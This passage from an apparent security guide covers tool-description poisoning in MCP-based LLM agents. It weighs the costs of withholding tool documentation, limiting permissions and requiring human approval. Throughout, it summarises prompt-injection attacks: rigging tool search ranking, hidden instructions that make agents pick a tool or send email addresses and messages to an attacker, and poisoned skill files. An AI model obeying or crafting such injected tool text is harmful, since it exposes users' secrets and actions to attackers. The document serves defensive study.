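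In *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) present ToolHijacker, a system that writes a malicious tool's description so that it matches likely requests and gets the model to choose the tool. The attacker doesn't need to see the victim's search system, model or other tools. The researchers added one such tool to a collection of 9,650 and sent requests for the kind of task it targeted. The search system returned the malicious tool among its top five results for 95% to 97% of these requests. The agent then chose it 70% to 96% of the time, depending on the model and version of the attack.

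Five kinds of cruder, handwritten injection did much worse, leading GPT-4o to choose the malicious tool in at most about 32% of cases. Shi, Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the search rarely returning them. On-demand loading therefore forces an attacker to write a description that looks relevant to a particular kind of request. That stops an addition tool from interfering with email, but not a hostile tool described as an email tool. The models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to persuade, but the search step could remain vulnerable because it ranks text by similarity without judging whether a tool is trustworthy.

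Using a language model to select tools creates a different weakness. Rai added a tool whose description included an instruction to choose it for every task, and a general-purpose model did so in all 39 tasks. Two milder wordings never worked. A smaller model trained to score each tool separately still selected the tool with the original wording in 62% of tasks. Rai concludes that operators should not treat a selector's output as permission to use a tool.

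### After the text has loaded

Once the agent finds a poisoned tool, the tool's full description still enters the context. The description may even be more effective when it loads late. Anthropic and OpenAI both add newly found tools at the current point in the conversation, not at the beginning with the operator's instructions, which gives a hostile description the same timing advantage as a hostile tool result. None of these experiments measured whether late loading raises the attack success rate.

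The text can also remain after the task that loaded it ends. In both companies' systems, a tool the model has found stays available for later turns. In most of the Claude Code sessions that Partee and colleagues ran, tools found in one session were still listed in the next. A single match could therefore expose the agent to a poisoned description well after the request that led to it.

Skill files carry a similar risk because an agent opens them to follow their instructions. *SkillHarm* (2026) tested poisoned skills on six agents. The attack succeeded and the agent also completed the user's task in 30.1% of runs with a fixed hostile payload, and in 19.6% of runs with skills that altered themselves. These cases are especially hard to notice because the user gets the expected result.

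An operator can prevent an attacker from manipulating the search ranking by building the index from trusted descriptions. Both companies let the operator's own software run the search, and OpenAI advises operators who supply new tools this way to expose only definitions they trust. An index may need only one trusted line per tool, and writing those lines is far less work than rewriting all the documentation for several hundred tools. But if the server's original text loads after the search, a hostile tool with an accurate one-line summary can still hijack the agent.

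## How should an operator decide how much documentation to show?

Withholding tool documentation makes sense when it prevents more loss from attacks than it causes through failed tasks. This can be true even if poisoned tools are rare. But operators can usually do better by replacing third-party documentation with their own or by limiting what the agent may do, because the agent then still has a description of how its tools work.

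### The break-even point

For a single task, withholding pays when

ΔS · V < q · Δa · L

where

- ΔS is the task success lost, as a fraction
- V is the value of a completed task
- q is the chance that the agent has a poisoned tool loaded
- Δa is the attack success removed when it does
- L is the loss from one successful attack

ΔS and Δa are the two differences defined in the first section. V and L convert both to amounts of money so that an operator can compare them.

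Take some illustrative numbers. Withholding costs 10 percentage points of task success (ΔS = 0.10), a completed task is worth $5, and a successful attack costs $50,000. The left side is then $0.50 per task. If withholding lowers the attack success rate by 15 points, the break-even value of q is

0.50 / (0.15 × 50,000) = 1 in 15,000

Withholding documentation helps less when the model already resists most attacks. If withholding lowers the attack success rate by only one percentage point, the break-even q rises to 1 in 1,000.

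Operators will find q hard to estimate because the results of surveys of public servers differ by a factor of more than 100. If one public server in 10,000 is poisoned and an agent loads tools from ten servers picked at random, q is about 1 in 1,000, which is well above the first break-even point and equal to the second. An operator who uses only established servers would have a lower q.

The inequality leaves out token savings. At an illustrative $3 per million tokens, removing 120 tokens from each of 50 tools saves 1.8 cents per model call, or 18 cents over a ten-call task, before any discount for cached text. That saving can matter when V is low. On-demand loading saves a similar amount without permanently removing the text.

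### Losses that happen only once

The formula counts a loss of L for every successful attack. That suits an attack that diverts a payment each time it works, but not one that steals a login key, because the attacker needs to steal the key only once, no matter how many tasks the agent runs while the poisoned server is installed.

The table uses the same illustrative values, except that the $50,000 loss can happen only once. It shows how likely it must be that the agent's tools include a poisoned one for withholding to break even. Withholding lowers the attack success rate from 15% to zero in the middle column and from 16% to 1% in the last column.

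| Tasks before someone notices the attack | No attacks succeed after the cut | 1% still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 7,300 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 370 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | Never pays |

If an attack succeeds on 1% of tasks, it is almost certain to succeed at least once in 1,000 tasks, so the operator has 100 failed tasks and still loses the key. This calculation treats tasks as independent, which overstates how quickly the attack succeeds. Even so, if some attacks still work after a cut, the cut mostly delays the loss, and the delay is useful only if someone is looking for signs of an attack.

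### How the answer changes with the deployment

Withholding can also cause harm through wrong actions, such as deleting the wrong file. Let Δw be the increase in wrong actions per task and C the average cost of one. The condition becomes

ΔS · V + Δw · C < q · Δa · L

If withholding documentation causes one extra wrong action per 100 tasks, and each wrong action costs $200, withholding adds an average of $2 to the cost of each task. No experiment has reliably measured how much withholding increases the rate of wrong actions.

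All the figures below are illustrative, and each row changes only one part of the first example.

| Deployment | Break-even q, Δa = 0.15 | Break-even q, Δa = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Wrong actions cost an extra $2 per task | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Read-only tools and public data, L = $500 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 10 |
| Agent holding valuable secrets, L = $1,000,000 | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

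First-party tools, whose text comes from the operator's own developers, have the same break-even points but a much lower q. If q is one in a million, withholding their documentation costs 50 cents per task and prevents less than a cent of expected loss.

Relying on the label "read-only" is risky because a tool that only fetches web pages can still send out a secret as part of a web address. The low value of L in the table applies only if the agent has no information worth stealing.

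Instead of withholding documentation, an operator can write replacement descriptions. If these block the same attacks and keep task success as high as it was with the original documentation, the only extra cost is the writing. At half an hour per tool and $60 an hour, describing ten tools costs $300. If withholding would lose $0.50 per task, the operator recovers that cost after 600 tasks. Where source code is available, the operator can generate descriptions from it and recover the cost almost immediately. Ye and colleagues did this for between one and eleven cents per tool.

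### Measuring the loss in task success

Published figures for ΔS range from almost nothing to 16 points, and Hasan and colleagues found that no combination of description components worked best for every model and domain. An operator therefore has to measure ΔS on the deployment's own tasks:

1. Collect tasks from real use, including ones that need several tools. Write an automatic check of the final result for each, since many documentation errors produce no error message.
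2. Prepare the documentation levels to compare. Hasan and colleagues released a "router" that switches between versions of a description at runtime, without changes to the server.
3. Run every task at every level with the same model, tools and settings, on test copies of any system that the agent can change.
4. For each reduced level, count the tasks that succeeded only with full text and those that succeeded only with the reduced text.

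The difference between the two counts in step 4, divided by the number of tasks, is ΔS. The number of tasks needed depends on D, the share whose outcome differs between the two levels. For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, it is approximately

n = (1.96 · √D + 0.84 · √(D − ΔS²))² / ΔS²

If 15% of tasks succeed only with the full text and 5% only with the reduced text, then ΔS is 0.10, D is 0.20 and n is about 155. If those shares are 20% and 10% instead, ΔS is unchanged, but D rises to 0.30 and n to about 235. Using different tasks at each level would take about 355 tasks per level to detect a fall in success rate from 70% to 60%.

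Two hundred tasks is a reasonable target, but the estimate will still be rough. If 30 tasks succeed only with the full text and 10 only with the reduced text, the 95% interval for ΔS runs from 4 to 16 points. If a successful task is worth $5, reducing the text costs $0.20 to $0.80 per task attempted.

Running each task several times reduces the noise from the model's variability, but it can't replace a wider range of tasks. An operator who compares several levels of documentation should also test the chosen level on tasks that weren't used to choose it, because its score on the original tasks will tend to be too high.

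### Measuring the reduction in attacks

An operator can start by testing attacks with only the full text, because withholding can't prevent more attacks than succeed with it. If 300 varied attempts all fail, the true success rate for attacks like those is probably below 1%, and so is Δa. In the first example, withholding would then be worthwhile only if q were above 1 in 1,000. Measuring such a small Δa directly would take roughly 800 to 1,600 attempts at each level, which is rarely worth the effort.

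If attacks succeed, the next step is to run them at each documentation level. Shaikh and Montaruli released their test software, mcpvenom, as open source. Each scenario is a file with a poisoned tool definition, a harmless request and a pattern that identifies a successful attack. An operator can edit these files, plant a fake secret, and direct stolen data to a local decoy server. The operator should also log calls at the hostile server as well as in the agent's transcript, because some frameworks disguise tool names in the transcript, which hides successful attacks.

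An operator can run the same attacks at every documentation level to measure how much withholding documentation helps against an attacker who doesn't know about it. To test against an attacker who does know, the operator can rewrite the attacks for each level. The rewritten attacks should use the text that is still open to injection at that level, which for a bare schema means names, error messages and other tool results.

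The two sets can give very different answers. In the earlier estimate from Shaikh and Montaruli's data, stripping descriptions lowered attack success by about 16 to 18 percentage points when the mix of attacks stayed the same, but by only five or six when attackers switched to the classes that still worked. With a Δa of 0.05, the break-even q in the first example is 1 in 5,000. Even the smaller estimate may overstate the benefit of withholding, because the remaining attacks were not rewritten to work against stripped descriptions. Shaikh and Montaruli cite AdapTools, a system whose adaptive attacks succeeded 2.13 times as often as fixed ones.

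For a fair comparison, the tester should put the same effort into attacks at each level of documentation and score the best attacks on new tasks. It also helps to check whether the agent can perform the action the attacker wants when the user openly requests it. If it can't, a failed attack at that level shows that the agent is incompetent, not that it is secure.

These measurements go out of date, so an operator should repeat them after any change of model or framework. Eight of the 18 model identifiers in Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment did not specify a dated version, so the same name could later refer to a different model.

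### Official and developer guidance

None of the official guidance discussed here recommends cutting tool descriptions. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes an attack on WhatsApp users in which a malicious server's descriptions manipulated the agent into exposing their messages. The server presented harmless text at installation and switched to hostile text after its second use. Yet the agency mostly recommends containing servers, using separate zones for sensitive data, sandboxes, filters on outgoing traffic and detailed logs. The length checks it recommends are for tool outputs and parameters, not descriptions.

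The *MCP Top 10*, a list of security risks from the software-security foundation OWASP, is still in beta. Its entry on tool poisoning is broader than the definition used here. It covers compromised tools, plugins and their outputs, so removing descriptions would address only part of the risk it describes.

Microsoft's *MCP03*, a guide to that entry, gives the example of a document summariser whose description contains a hidden instruction to collect email addresses and send them to an outside site. The instruction is 89 characters long, so a length limit might not remove it. Even if the operator deleted the instruction, the summariser's code could copy every document it receives.

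The Model Context Protocol specification relies heavily on human oversight. It recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that applications make clear which tools the model can see and show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. These are recommendations for clients. Servers must validate inputs and sanitise outputs, but a malicious server can ignore those requirements.

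Advice from model developers favours longer tool descriptions. Anthropic's *Define tools* calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and suggests at least three or four sentences per tool. Its example of a poor definition adds only one short sentence, "Gets the stock price for a ticker", to a bare schema and leaves the parameter unexplained. OpenAI suggests on-demand loading when there are many functions or large schemas.

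Much of the conflict comes from different assumptions about who writes the tool descriptions. Anthropic is advising developers who describe tools for their own applications, so more detail gives the model more accurate information. The security guidance assumes that some servers are hostile, in which case longer descriptions give an attacker more room to hide malicious instructions. An operator who writes their own detailed descriptions of third-party tools can follow both kinds of advice.

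Software vendors also disagree about who should protect the agent. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five disclosures of problems to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of the MCP software kit replied that hosts should review tool calls. LangChain, a popular agent framework, said its library should pass on the server's information unchanged. Microsoft answered that its AutoGen documentation treats MCP servers as trusted. An operator shouldn't assume that another layer has checked the descriptions.

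### Limiting what an attack can do

Permission limits lower L, and they work whether the hostile instruction arrives in a description, a parameter name or a tool result. In their March post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers explain that it is dangerous to combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An email search tool may be harmless in one session but dangerous in another where the agent can also send data out. The maintainers advise operators who need a guarantee to use network controls or sandboxing rather than rely on a tool's own annotations.

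An operator can reduce risk by narrowing a tool's permissions, without changing its description. The NSA guidance describes a GitHub server that users gave blanket access, which let malicious or compromised tools read private repositories and publish their contents in public ones. Access to a single repository would have limited the damage.

**Separating private data from outbound channels.** An operator can give public tools, such as weather services, to an agent that handles only public data, and run a local server for private data. If one agent needs both public tools and private data, the host can block outgoing calls or require approval for them once the agent has read private data.

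A filter on outgoing traffic offers limited protection because the hostile server is often an approved destination. About half of Shaikh and Montaruli's successful attacks used the hostile server's own tools. A server running locally in a sandbox without network access could not have forwarded the data.

Asking a person to approve tool calls works best for a few important actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to new recipients, because people who have to approve every call soon stop reading the requests. In some clients, they also have to scroll sideways to see a long value, so the approval dialog has to show every value in full, including the recipient.

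Some advice on tool design makes these limits harder to apply. To reduce confusion between tools, Anthropic recommends combining related operations, such as creating, reviewing and merging code changes, into one tool with an `action` parameter. A host that sets permissions only by tool name then can't allow reviews while blocking merges. To do that, it also has to check the value of `action`.

Limits on the agent can make withholding documentation unnecessary. Suppose, for example, that q is 1 in 5,000 and that attacks succeed 16% of the time with full text and 1% with a bare schema. Suppose also that the limits reduce L from $50,000 to $1,000 but block 2% of legitimate tasks.

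| Setting | Value of failed tasks | Expected attack loss | Total per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, no limits | $0.00 | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| Bare schema, no limits | $0.50 | $0.10 | $0.60 |
| Full text, limits | $0.10 | $0.03 | $0.13 |
| Bare schema, limits | $0.60 | Under $0.01 | $0.60 |

Withholding is worthwhile here if the operator does nothing else, but once the limits are in place it costs far more than it saves. This result depends on the limits reducing L by a factor of 50, which is plausible when they keep a valuable key away from the agent, but not when the agent's job is to make large payments. Limits also do little against selection manipulation, because the call itself is permitted.

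### Defensible settings

These settings are starting points for the local tests. The first two assume that the agent already has only the permissions its work requires.

| Deployment | Documentation setting | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First-party tools | Full, detailed text | GPT-4's success on hard ToolTalk tasks fell from 50% to 34% without it |
| A few third-party tools | Text written by the operator or generated from code, with schema changes pinned | Agents in Ye and colleagues' test did slightly better with generated text than with the originals |
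| Dozens or hundreds of third-party tools | On-demand loading, with trusted text in both the index and the loaded definitions | Partee and colleagues found little change in success with 100 tools; Shi, Yuan and colleagues manipulated a search through a tool's description |
| Read-only tools and public data, no secrets | The server's text, without filler or repetition | There is little to steal, and removing repetition did no measurable harm in Gao and colleagues' test |
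| Unknown server, simple one-call tasks, nobody to write descriptions | Bare schema | GPT-4 failed only two more of ToolTalk's 28 easy tasks |
| Unknown server and an agent with valuable secrets | Separate agents; if that is impossible, a bare schema with names chosen by the operator, and approval of every outgoing call | Kosman's attack through a parameter name; NSA advice to separate data zones |
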